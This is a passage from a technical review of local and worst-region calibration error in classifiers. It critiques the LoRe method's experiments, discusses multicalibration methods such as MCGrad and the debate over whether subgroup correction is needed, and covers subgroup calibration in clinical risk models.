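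Small groups are a problem here too, because their estimates vary so much that the bootstrap cannot learn the largest deviation reliably. Cherian and Candès therefore scale the deviations with a threshold $p_*$ for the group's share of the data. In their recommended version, the margin for a group with share $q$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\max(q,\,p_*)^{3/2}}{q^2}.$$

Above the threshold, this is $1/\sqrt q$, the usual dependence on sample size. Below it, the margin grows much faster. With $p_*=0.01$, a group with 0.1% of the data has a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 1%, whereas $1/\sqrt q$ scaling would make it about three times as wide. The bound is still valid for the smaller group but almost certainly useless.

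The guarantee holds only for large samples. In one set of simulations, all the bounds should have held together in 90% of trials, but they did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% of trials with 1,600.

An auditor may prefer a list of problem groups to bounds on every group. Cherian and Candès also provide a method that limits the expected share of false entries in such a list. They applied it to COMPAS with a limit of 10%, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

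*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds on this work with a test of whether a group's error exceeds a stated tolerance. The test gives a lower bound on the error. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, the auditor can conclude that there is an error but not that it exceeds the tolerance. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, which catch more violations near the tolerance but also raise more false alarms.

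These methods for listing groups do not transfer directly to kernel neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues prove their limit on false entries for groups that do not overlap. Cherian and Candès also allow overlapping groups, but only if the performance measure takes only the values 0 and 1, and residuals take other values. Both proofs also require every group's share of the population to stay above a fixed minimum.

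### Pooling small groups towards the overall mean

We can also improve the estimates themselves by moving each one towards the overall mean, and moving the noisiest ones furthest. Let $s_g$ be the average residual in group $g$, $\bar s$ the mean over groups, $v_g$ the sampling variance of $s_g$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true errors between groups. The pooled estimate is

$$\tilde s_g=\bar s+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_g}\,(s_g-\bar s).$$

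Suppose $\bar s$ is zero, $\tau$ is 0.05 and the accuracy is 0.9. For a group of ten cases, the fraction is 0.22, so an observed error of 0.40 becomes 0.09. For a group of 1,000, the fraction is 0.97, so an error of 0.10 hardly changes. The maximum of the pooled estimates is therefore much less likely to come from a small group whose error is large by chance.

We have to estimate $\tau^2$ from the same data. Lum and colleagues do this by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups. A bootstrap interval for $\tau^2$ requires a second subtraction, because resampling adds its own noise. With both corrections, their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

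Pooling gives good estimates on average across groups, but the estimate for a single group can be badly wrong. A group of ten cases with a true error of 0.50 would get a pooled estimate of 0.11 on average. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a related objection to Bayesian models, which often pool groups this way. It accepts that these models may be more accurate than separate estimates, but argues that they don't support the kind of statistical and ethical assessment that a confidence interval allows.

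The formula also assumes that small groups resemble large ones. Xiong and colleagues found that most image classifiers are more overconfident on isolated images, which suggests otherwise. Pooling a sparse neighbourhood towards the mean of other sparse neighbourhoods would be safer.

### Regions too small to judge

All of these remedies reduce the influence of noise by making errors in the smallest regions harder to detect. A minimum region size excludes those regions, weighting and pooling shrink their measured errors, and splitting the data leaves them with even fewer cases. Simultaneous bounds keep them, but with margins so wide that almost any error is possible.

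Noise is hard to keep out of the maximum when regions are small. Suppose a region has ten test cases and the classifier gets all ten right. If we chose the region in advance, we could say with 95% confidence that the classifier's accuracy there is at least 74%. If we are checking 1,000 regions together, that bound drops to 37%, so a classifier with confidence 0.9 could still be wrong on about half of the inputs in this region. Five mistakes out of ten would not prove miscalibration either, since chance alone usually produces at least one such region among 1,000, even if the classifier is 90% accurate in all of them.

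Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject the goal of protecting every possible subgroup because it would essentially require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

Labelling more cases near the anchor would reduce the noise. If a region contains 0.1% of inputs, an evaluator would need about 200,000 random cases to get 200 from it. But kernel weights depend only on features and confidence, so the evaluator can search unlabelled inputs for cases near the anchor and have experts label only those. If even unlabelled examples are rare, as they may be for an uncommon disease, the classifier's calibration in that region stays unknown.

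## Whether a lower maximum means better subgroup calibration and decisions

Luo and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether lowering MLCE has practical benefits. One measured calibration in subgroups of people, and the other measured the loss from decisions about when to answer. Both compared LoRe (local recalibration), a method Luo and colleagues developed, with methods that ignore where an input lies in feature space.

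### How LoRe works

LoRe replaces an input's confidence with the kernel-weighted accuracy of held-out cases in the same confidence bin:

$$\hat p'(x)=\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}w_i\,c_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the normalised kernel weight of held-out case $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier labels that case correctly and 0 if not. The result equals the neighbours' weighted mean confidence minus their signed local error $s_\gamma(x)$. The predicted label stays the same.

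Suppose the six invented cases in the 0.4–0.5 bin are the held-out data and the bandwidth is 0.5. A new input in that bin with the same feature as case 1 is among the three correct predictions, so its new confidence is 2.119/2.406 = 0.88. An input with the same feature as case 6 is among the wrong predictions and gets 0.12.

A very large bandwidth would give both inputs 0.50, the accuracy of the whole bin, so LoRe becomes histogram binning. A very small bandwidth would give each input the outcome of its nearest neighbour, which is 1 at case 1 and 0 at case 6. The paper's formula for this second limit picks the case with the smallest kernel weight, but it should pick the one with the largest. Luo and colleagues use the same bandwidths for LoRe as for measuring MLCE.

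The new confidence from LoRe is as noisy as an estimated local error. If the true accuracy is 0.9 and the effective sample size is 10, the new confidence will be off by about 0.07 on average, so LoRe would slightly worsen a confidence that was off by 0.05. LoRe helps where the local error is larger than the noise.

### The subgroup experiment

Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on four tasks and measured calibration in groups that LoRe was not told about.

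| Task | Prediction | Groups | Test cases | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Whether a US community's violent crime rate is above the median | Most common race | 500 | 60 |
| Hair colour | Hair colour in photographs of faces (CelebA) | Hair type | 19,962 | 20 |
| Hair type | Hair type in the same photographs | Hair colour | 19,962 | 20 |
| COMPAS | Whether an offender will commit another violent crime within two years | Race | 1,000 | 60 |

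Their outcome measure is the worst group-wise MCE, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any combination of group and confidence bin. Here are the means over training runs for the first two tasks.

| Method | Crime | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.588 | 0.407 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Histogram binning | 0.515 | 0.218 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.596 | 0.615 |
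| Training with the MMCE penalty | 0.526 | 0.429 |
| Temperature scaling within each group | 0.423 | 0.673 |
| Histogram binning within each group | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| LoRe with t-SNE features | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| LoRe with PCA features | 0.392 | 0.167 |

LoRe has the lowest error on both tasks, even against methods that use group membership. Across all four tasks, it reduced the worst group-wise MCE by an average of 50% compared with no recalibration, and by 24% compared with the best method that uses neither groups nor features. The differences on the crime task are far larger than the uncertainty from averaging 60 runs, although these runs reuse the same data.

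Luo and colleagues also calculated how closely several metrics follow the worst group-wise MCE. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Metric | Crime | Hair colour | Hair type | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| MCE | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Log-loss | 0.54 | 0.05 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (squared error) | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| MLCE, t-SNE features | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
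| MLCE, PCA features | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

MLCE has the highest correlation on every task. If we take these figures at face value, MLCE accounts for a third to two thirds of the variance in the worst group-wise MCE, and ECE for almost none.

### Could chance produce the correlation?

MLCE and the worst group-wise MCE are both maxima over small sets of cases from the same test set, so they can rise and fall together by chance. Suppose ten cases form both a demographic group and an isolated neighbourhood, and the other groups and neighbourhoods are large. Even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated, these ten cases would nearly always set both maxima, and the two metrics would be almost perfectly correlated across test sets.

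The crime task is especially prone to this problem because Luo and colleagues divide its only 500 test cases among five racial groups and five confidence bins. If a combination of group and bin contains a single case at confidence 0.7, its gap is 0.3 or 0.7, even if the classifier is correct on 70% of such cases.

The results for histogram binning within each group suggest that this noise is large. The method sets each confidence to the held-out accuracy for that group and bin, so with plenty of data it would bring the worst group-wise MCE close to zero. On the crime task, the worst group-wise MCE was still 0.542. Nearly all of that must come from small samples, either in the held-out data, which makes the new confidences inaccurate, or in the test data, where measured accuracy can differ from a correct confidence by chance.

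A better test would measure MLCE on one half of the test cases and the worst group-wise MCE on the other, so that the same chance errors could not raise both metrics. Luo and colleagues did not do this, and they give no perfect-calibration baseline for either metric.

The correlations may also reflect differences between recalibration methods. Luo and colleagues don't say which runs they include, but if they pooled all the methods, LoRe's runs would have low values on both metrics and the others would have higher ones. That alone would produce a positive correlation, even if MLCE were unrelated to subgroup performance among classifiers recalibrated with the same method.

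LoRe's MLCE is low partly because LoRe was fitted with the same kind of features and the same bandwidths as the metric. On ImageNet, LoRe still had an advantage in MLCE when the metric used features from a different network. The subgroup results are less open to this objection because the worst group-wise MCE doesn't use a kernel or feature map. They are reasonable evidence that LoRe helps subgroups, but not that MLCE is what identifies the benefit.

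Even the subgroup results may not reflect better calibration, because a recalibration method can lower the worst group-wise MCE by moving confidences out of sparsely filled bins. In the extreme case, giving every input the classifier's overall accuracy as its confidence would put all test cases in one bin and leave only one gap per group. The experiment doesn't include this baseline, so we can't tell how much of LoRe's improvement comes from having fewer sparsely filled bins.

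### Problems with the baseline and the groups

The isotonic regression results on the two tabular tasks look wrong. ECE rose from 15.1% to 30.6% on the crime task and from 3.6% to 34.4% on COMPAS. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on the held-out data, and the candidates include the function that leaves every confidence unchanged. It should therefore do little harm on new data of the same kind.

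On COMPAS, however, the Brier score doubled from 0.124 to 0.253, and log-loss rose from 0.408 to 0.707. A confidence of 0.5 for every case would give almost the same scores, 0.25 and 0.693. This points to a mistake in the implementation. Such a mistake wouldn't affect LoRe's lead on the crime task, because histogram binning was a stronger baseline than isotonic regression there. But if the isotonic runs were included in the correlations between ECE and the worst group-wise MCE, the correlations for crime and COMPAS are unreliable. On the two hair tasks, isotonic regression had a normal ECE of about 2.5%, and the correlation was still close to zero or negative.

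The hair tasks have a different flaw, because "bald" is both a label the classifier predicts and one of the groups. Suppose a classifier labels a set of similar photographs "bald" with confidence 0.6, and 60% of the people in them are bald. Its confidence is right for the whole set, but every prediction is correct among the bald people, so the gap in that group is 0.40. A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore may not score zero on this measure.

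The choice of groups also favoured MLCE, because the features could plausibly separate them. Hair is visible in photographs, and the crime and COMPAS datasets record race. A low MLCE does not guarantee good calibration for a group that the features don't capture.

### When to answer and when to defer

The second experiment concerns a system that can return "unsure" instead of a label, for example by calling a human operator. Let $u$ be the cost of "unsure" and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer. If the probability of a correct answer is $p$, answering has an expected cost of $w(1-p)$. It is cheaper to answer when this is less than $u$, which means

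$$p>1-\frac{u}{w}.$$

If a mistake costs ten times as much as deferring, the system should answer only above 0.9.

Local errors affect the decision when they put the confidence on the wrong side of the threshold. In the earlier example with two equally common kinds of input, the classifier has confidence 0.8 on both but is right 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other. The table shows the average loss per input when "unsure" has a loss of 1.

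| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Cost at confidence 0.8 | Cost with exact confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the original classifier answers everything when it should defer on the less reliable kind. In the third, it defers on everything when it should answer the more reliable kind. ECE is zero before and after the correction, so it does not reflect the saving.

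Luo and colleagues applied the threshold rule to a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet and calculated the total reward for different ratios of $w$ to $u$. LoRe gave the highest reward over a wide range of ratios and also had a lower MLCE than the other recalibration methods.

But LoRe also had the lowest ECE, 0.007, compared with 0.037 without recalibration and 0.011 with isotonic regression. Better average calibration could explain at least part of the gain. Comparing two methods with the same ECE but different MLCEs would be more informative.

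Total reward is also a poor test of the maximum, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.9 in a region where it is right only 40% of the time. A wrong answer has a loss of 5, deferring has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The classifier answers when it should defer, which raises its expected loss by 2 per input in that region. If the region contains 0.1% of inputs, the average loss over all inputs rises by only 0.002. The ImageNet experiment is evidence that LoRe's corrections are useful overall, but the result could have been the same even if LoRe had not repaired the worst region.

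### Log-loss and Brier score as alternatives

Lavi and colleagues argue that we should judge recalibration mainly by log-loss and the Brier score. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Neither needs bins, a kernel or a feature map.

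In one example, two regions are equally common, and the outcome has a probability of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A classifier that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an ECE of zero and a log-loss of 0.693. Local recalibration moves the predictions to 0.6 and 0.4, closer to the true probabilities, and lowers log-loss to 0.632. But ECE rises to 0.1 because the two regions' errors no longer cancel.

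This is a good argument against ranking local methods by ECE, but it does not apply to MLCE. If the features separate the regions, the new predictions lower MLCE from 0.2 to 0.1, just as they lower log-loss.

Lavi and colleagues also object that a method which recalibrates within bins has an unfair advantage on metrics that use the same bins. LoRe has the same advantage when MLCE uses LoRe's kernel.

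Proper scoring rules have a direct connection to the decision to answer or defer. Fix the cost of a mistake at 1 and let the cost of deferring take every value between 0 and 1 equally often. For an input with confidence $p$, let $c$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging the cost over all values of $u$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \text{cost}\;du=\tfrac12(p-c)^2+\tfrac12(1-c).$$

Recalibration does not change $c$, so the average cost falls by exactly half the reduction in squared error. The Brier score of the confidence is therefore a natural metric when we don't know the costs and care about the average over all inputs.

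The Brier score can't replace a worst-region figure, however. Classifier B, from earlier, is off by 0.50 on 4% of X-rays, which adds 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 to its Brier score. Classifier D is off by 0.10 on every X-ray, which also adds 0.01. But MLCE is 0.50 for B and 0.10 for D.

Taking the worst Brier score across regions would not solve this, because the score also includes the unpredictability of the outcomes. A region with accuracy 0.5 and exact confidences has a squared error of 0.25. A region with accuracy 0.9 and confidence 0.6 has a squared error of only 0.18, of which 0.09 comes from unpredictability and 0.09 from confidences that are off by 0.30. The worst score would therefore come from the first region, which is harder to predict but has no calibration error.

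The Brier score and log-loss can also move in opposite directions. On Luo and colleagues' hair colour task, LoRe with t-SNE features cut the worst group-wise MCE by more than half and improved the Brier score from 0.641 to 0.613, but slightly worsened log-loss, from 0.617 to 0.623.

### Local recalibration since 2022

LoRe did less well in later work by other researchers. Lavi and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, which recalibrates by cluster. Averaged over six tabular datasets, LoRe's log-loss was 0.326, better than no recalibration (0.376) but worse than Platt scaling (0.300), which uses only the classifier's scores. LoRe was also slightly worse than Platt scaling on LCE (0.587 against 0.577), the metric it was designed to improve.

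This may not be a fair test of the original LoRe method. Lavi and colleagues at one point describe LoRe's neighbourhoods as based on the classifier's output scores, while Luo and colleagues measure similarity in feature space. If the baseline used scores alone, it lacked the feature-space information that makes LoRe local. Noise may also explain the result, because LoRe relies on only the cases near the input, while Platt scaling fits two parameters to the whole held-out set.

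Two papers from October 2026 use neighbourhoods more cautiously. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, combine local evidence with an ordinary recalibration method. They first apply a method such as temperature scaling to get a probability $\pi_k(x)$ for each class $k$. They then find the $m$ nearest held-out cases and calculate the share that belong to class $k$, with a small adjustment to avoid zeros. If $q_k(x)$ is that share, the final probability is

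$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_k(x)+\alpha\,q_k(x).$$

For each input, the method chooses the $m$ and weight $\alpha$ that give the lowest log-loss when it predicts each nearby held-out case without using that case's own label. With 10,000 held-out cases, $m$ lies between 10 and 50. If the local evidence is poor, $\alpha$ can fall to zero, which leaves the first method's probabilities unchanged.

A simulation with known true probabilities shows why blending is safer than replacement. Where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the label frequencies of the 50 nearest cases were off by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.107 for the classifier's own probabilities. Over all test cases, however, the classifier was more accurate, with an average error of 0.094 compared with 0.106 for the frequencies. LoRe also replaces the classifier's estimate with a local one, but it keeps some of the original information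 by using only cases in the same confidence bin.

In another simulation, Wang and colleagues gave different regions different calibration errors, which is the situation MLCE is meant to detect. Temperature scaling gave a log-loss of 0.848, and adding the local correction lowered it to 0.781. A multiclass form of isotonic regression, which ignores the features, gave a similar 0.787. For this test, the paper reports only log-loss, accuracy and two average calibration errors. The calibration error of the worst region could have shown whether isotonic regression left one region badly calibrated.

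Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, is applied earlier, during training. It penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for each training case and those for its ten nearest neighbours in the network's own feature space. NeSCal had a lower log-loss than standard training in all 11 of their main comparisons. After temperature scaling of every model, it had the lowest log-loss of the eight training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular comparisons.

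They also work out when this smoothing can help. Suppose two neighbours have the same predicted label, true probabilities of being correct $a_i$ and $a_j$, and confidence errors $e_i$ and $e_j$. Replacing both confidences with their average reduces the total expected squared calibration error exactly when

$$(a_i-a_j)^2<\mathbb E\big[(e_i-e_j)^2\big],$$

where the expectation is over random variation in training. Only the difference between the errors matters, so averaging cannot remove an error that the neighbours share. If a classifier gives every X-ray from the old scanner a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 40% of them, averaging neighbouring confidences leaves them all at 0.9. This is the kind of region that produces a high MLCE. LoRe could correct it because it uses the held-out outcomes.

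Horowitz and Gal select and compare models by log-loss, partly because strong smoothing can lower ECE while making predictions less accurate. They also report average LCE, leaving out bins with 20 or fewer cases. Improving log-loss doesn't always improve average LCE. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, NeSCal lowered log-loss from 1.470 to 1.413 compared with standard training, but average LCE rose from 0.18% to 0.20%.

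None of these three papers reports a value labelled MLCE in its main results. Lavi and colleagues report only LCE, although their values are too large to be ordinary averages over inputs. Of the newer local recalibration methods covered here, only LoCal Nets has published MLCE values, and its paper does not test whether those values predict errors in named subgroups. The claim that MLCE tracks subgroup calibration therefore still depends on the four tasks Luo and colleagues chose.

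## When worst-region calibration matters for a deployed classifier

Suppose a system can answer or return "unsure". The penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for "unsure" and 0 for a correct answer, so by the threshold rule from the previous section the system answers when its confidence is above 0.9. In one region, its confidence is 0.95 but it is right only 70% of the time. The average penalty for answering there is 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is 2 more per case than the penalty for returning "unsure".

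If this region makes up 1% of traffic, answering there instead of deferring adds 0.02 to the average loss per case. Suppose the system also has a confidence of 0.95 on all other inputs and is right on 95% of them. The average loss on those inputs is 0.5, so the bad region raises the total loss by only about 4%. But a clinic that sees only inputs from the region loses 2 more per case than it would by deferring every time, which triples its loss.

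### From a local error to a loss

Write $w$ for the cost of a wrong answer, $u$ for the cost of "unsure" and $t=1-u/w$ for the threshold. For simplicity, assume that all inputs in a region have the same confidence $p$ and the same true accuracy $a$. If $p$ is above the threshold and $a$ is below it, the system answers when it should defer, and the loss per case is

$$w(1-a)-u=w(t-a).$$

If $p$ is below the threshold $t$ and $a$ is above it, the system defers when it should answer and loses $w(a-t)$. If both are on the same side, the decision is right and the miscalibration causes no loss.

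When there is a loss, the threshold lies between $p$ and $a$, so the loss cannot exceed $w\,|p-a|$, which is $w$ times the region's LCE. In the example, this limit is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the actual loss is 2. Now let $q_r$ be the share of region $r$ among the inputs of some user. That user's average loss from miscalibration satisfies

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;w\sum_r q_r\,\mathrm{LCE}_r\;\le\;w\cdot\mathrm{MLCE}.$$

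The sum in the middle is the average LCE for that user's mix of inputs. A test set gives this average only for its own mix. MLCE limits the loss for every mix, as long as confidence and accuracy within each region stay the same, so it matters when a user's mix may differ a lot from the test set's.

### Four situations in which the worst region matters

A person or site may keep sending inputs from the worst region. Suppose a patient has an implant that puts all of their scans in a region where the classifier's confidence is 0.95 but its accuracy is 70%. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten scans is 97%. A reader who trusts the classifier's confidence would expect 40%.

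The mix of inputs can also shift towards the region for everyone. If the region's share grows from 1% to 20%, the loss grows from 0.02 to 0.40 per case. When we can bound such shifts, we can use the tail mean $T_{1/k}$ from the comparison of average and maximum instead of the maximum itself. If no kind of input becomes more than $k$ times as common as in testing, the new average LCE is at most $T_{1/k}$, the mean LCE of the worst $1/k$ of the tested inputs. For $k = 20$, this is the worst 5%. If the confidences outside the bad region are exact, the tail mean is 0.25 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.05, which limits the loss to 0.50 per case.

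None of these limits hold if accuracy within a region changes, for example because a new scanner produces different images. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that a predictor corrected on many groups can adapt to some new populations without retraining, but says the scope of this guarantee needs more general study.

Worst-region calibration matters when people can choose the classifier's inputs. A fraudster who discovers that a payment filter confidently approves one kind of fraudulent transaction can send only that kind. Even if similar transactions made up only 0.01% of past traffic, that share is then a poor guide to future losses.

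When a fixed confidence threshold triggers an action, the region with the largest LCE may not cause the greatest loss. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. A region with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.85 has an LCE of 0.25 but causes no loss, because deferring is right either way. A region with confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.80 has an LCE of only 0.11 but causes a loss of 1 per case, because the system acts when it should defer. An evaluator who knows the threshold and the costs should therefore rank regions by loss. MLCE is more useful when several users with different costs rely on the same confidences.

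### When the average is enough

The average is enough when one party bears all the losses, the mix of inputs is stable and no region has to meet its own performance standard. Suppose a retailer uses the classifier from the opening example to sort a million of its own product photos a year. The bad region costs it 20,000 units a year. The retailer should repair the region if the repair costs less than that, just as it would if the same loss were spread evenly over all the photos.

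Suppose instead that the photos belong to outside sellers, and that wrongly labelled products disappear from search results. A seller whose whole catalogue falls in the poorly calibrated region gets no benefit from the classifier's good average calibration.

### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a recalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models with yes-or-no outcomes. Engineers list the features that might matter, such as age and country, but don't have to define groups, which Tax and colleagues found many engineers struggle to do.

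MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It works in rounds:

1. Take the model's current score for each case and add it to the case's features.
2. Train the trees to correct the score.
3. Use the corrected score as the current score and start again. Stop when the loss on held-out cases no longer falls.

The score is one of the features, so a tree can single out people in one country with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and correct only their scores. The method needs several rounds because each correction moves cases into other score ranges.

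To limit overfitting, MCGrad requires the sum of $f(1-f)$ over the cases in each tree leaf to be at least 20, where $f$ is the predicted probability of a positive outcome. A leaf needs about 220 cases if $f$ is 0.9 and about 2,000 if $f$ is 0.99. The minimum number of cases is therefore highest where one outcome is rare and a few unexpected outcomes could distort the estimate.

On one of Meta's platforms, engineers compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live tests of 27 models. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of them and replaced Platt scaling in those models. On a second platform, it lowered ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth. In a later period, ECE rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures from the first period and found that most came from mistakes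 in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations.

The ECE results are weak evidence that local correction helps, because the models on the second platform had not been recalibrated before, and a simple method might have done as well. The results on the first platform are stronger evidence, because MCGrad improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 24 of the 27 models. That area depends only on how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so MCGrad must have used the features to separate cases that the old scores had ranked poorly.

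But all the production figures are averages over a model's traffic. They are good evidence that local correction helps when losses are pooled. We can't tell from them whether the worst region improved.

Tax and colleagues measured calibration error within groups on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the original model. Over a large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the noise-weighted maximum by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Over a short list of groups chosen by hand, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and isotonic regression by 16%.

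Correction reduced the maximum error over the generated groups by between 3% on the smallest dataset, with 11,079 cases, and 93% on one with 3.2 million. Part of this range comes from the metric, which divides each error by its expected noise. On the smallest dataset, the maximum before correction was 3.9 standard deviations. Chance alone would typically produce about that much in the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups, so there may have been little real error to remove.

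Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove that this kind of method can achieve a low error on every group in a collection if the trees can express a separate correction for each group in each score range. Earlier theory covered only the average over groups. The guarantee requires rounding the final scores to a limited set of values, since otherwise the calibration error can be arbitrarily large. It also weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so it is weak for small groups.

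### Evidence that special correction is often unnecessary

Correcting a model on many groups uses labelled data that could have trained the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether correction is the better use of that data. In their main experiments, the uncorrected model trained on all the data, while each correction method required holding some out.

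They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, all with yes-or-no outcomes, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. On the tabular data alone, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times. Here is the highest smoothed ECE in any group on MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Original model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
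|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm gave a statistically significant improvement for the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall, but the other three improved a lot. Across all five tabular datasets, Hansen and colleagues found no significant benefit for neural networks in general, although a mortgage application dataset was a partial exception, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07.

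All six models have the same value, 0.104, and the same accuracy after correction, 83.5%, which is suspicious. Most likely, the selected setting gave all the data to the correction algorithm and left none to train the original model. Hansen and colleagues included this setting in their search. If it was selected, the algorithm replaced the support vector machine rather than repairing it.

On images and text, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases. The largest reduction was from about 0.07 to 0.02, for a classifier of tissue images. On a dataset of online comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032. Isotonic regression does not use the groups, so much of the error must have been shared by many comments with similar scores. On product reviews,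 the error was 0.047 with the multicalibration algorithm and 0.078 with isotonic regression, but the multicalibration algorithm also reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

Given these results, a sensible policy is to measure the error in each group first, then try an ordinary recalibration method, and use a multicalibration algorithm only if a large error remains.

However, the study covers only groups that the researchers named, each with more than 0.5% of the data, and not unnamed regions like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in language models. Noise could also hide differences between methods. In a dataset the size of MEPS, the smallest allowed group has about 55 cases, and fewer in the test set. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a gap of about 0.04 in such a group.

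### Replies to Hansen and colleagues

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, reply that correction is necessary in general. Their method corrects the original model by adding small decision trees that split on its score and on group membership. It lowered the worst group's smoothed ECE from 0.291 to 0.089 for skin lesions, from 0.282 to 0.087 for income above $50,000, and from 0.119 to 0.025 for toxic comments.

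This contradicts Hansen and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they also found large benefits for badly calibrated models, and the original income model was linear and badly calibrated. Jin and colleagues also kept the original model's training set fixed, so it was never trained on the correction data. A much simpler correction, which only matches the average prediction to the average outcome in each group, achieved 0.094 on income. Jin and colleagues do not compare their method with isotonic regression or Platt scaling.

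Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that correcting groups can reduce predictive performance. On Tax and colleagues' benchmarks, isotonic regression performed far worse than MCGrad, and MCGrad improved log-loss by an average of 10%. But five of their 11 datasets have more than a million cases, while Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset has 200,000. With more data, a flexible method can learn more from the features, and setting some cases aside does less harm.

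In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon still treated the value of separate correction as an open question. The answer probably depends on how well calibrated the original model is and how much data each group has.

### Subgroups in clinical risk scores

In medicine, calibration usually matters for each subgroup separately, because an accurate prediction for one patient doesn't make up for another's missed treatment. In *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, Mathew and colleagues tested PREVENT, a set of equations for predicting the risk of cardiovascular disease, on 2.5 million US veterans. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.09 overall but 1.29 among non-Hispanic Black veterans, whose risk the equations underpredicted. Recalibration only partly closed the gap.

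The same article warns that the way outcomes are counted can exaggerate such gaps. Hong and colleagues validated PREVENT in 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system using the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats people who die of other causes as if they could still develop the disease. Suppose 50 of 100 patients soon die of cancer and 10 of the remaining 50 then develop heart disease. The true rate is 10%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 20%, so a correct prediction of 10% looks far too low. The effect is largest in subgroups with many deaths from other causes, which at Duke included Black patients and patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Mathew and colleagues accounted for deaths from other causes and still found a gap, so the counting method cannot fully explain it.

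Errors can also cancel between groups. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, fitted a model of death in hospital to 487 patients. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, but 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, but 10 died. The predicted and observed totals are both 41, as we would expect when a logistic regression is tested on the same patients it was fitted to. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak (p = 0.048), and each group's uncertainty interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths includes 1.

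Calibration errors can also cancel within a group. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* found that the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. But the average absolute calibration error was 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the other groups. The difference is small, but the ratio does not show it.

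### What medical guidance asks for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline by Collins, Moons and colleagues for reporting clinical prediction models, recommends giving performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describing any recalibration for particular groups or settings. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the technical documentation of high-risk systems to include their accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they are meant to be used.

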